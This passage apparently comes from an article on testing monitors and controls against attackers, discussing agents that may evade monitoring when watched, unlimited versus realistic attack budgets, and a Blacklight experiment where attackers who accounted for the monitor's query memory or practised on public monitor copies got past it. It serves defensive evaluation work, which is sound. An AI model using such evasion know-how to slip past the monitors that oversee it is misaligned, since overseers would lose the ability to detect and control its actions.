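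The agent may still recognise that someone is watching. Lu therefore requires the outer controls to hold even if the agent changes its behaviour to evade monitoring. The article proposes a design but reports no experiment, so it is unknown how much silence changes what agents do in tests.

### Unlimited attackers and realistic budgets

Eykholt and colleagues object to tests that give the attacker unlimited free attempts. They trace the practice to *Obfuscated Gradients*, which argued that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". Under that standard, a defence gets no credit for slowing or exposing an attacker, and almost every defence looks useless.

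A test that gives the attacker unlimited attempts would miss the protection a monitor provides against attackers with less knowledge or money. In one experiment, an attacker who could query an image classifier succeeded in all 100 trials without monitoring, but in only 13 when Blacklight was looking for series of similar queries. An attacker who allowed for how many past queries Blacklight stored, and who could afford enough additional ones, succeeded almost every time. A test with unlimited attempts would record only this last result.

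The reply is that a budget that is realistic today will soon be too low. Suppose the price of an attempt halves every year. An attacker who can afford 100 attempts today could afford 1,000 in a little over three years, and in the invented table, success with joint verdicts would rise from 16% to 41%. Better attacking models could make this happen sooner. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four real cases that also support the reply, because in each one the attacker could freely query the target or a copy of it. They regard this free access as a failure of ordinary security that operators could have prevented.

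A realistic budget is therefore most trustworthy when the operator enforces it, for example by limiting attempts across all accounts and making new accounts hard to obtain. The operator can then base its decision on the part of the curve near that limit and use the rest to judge how soon to test again. But it cannot limit attempts it never sees. If one of the monitors runs on a publicly available model, an attacker can practise against a copy, so the tester should assume an unlimited budget against that monitor.
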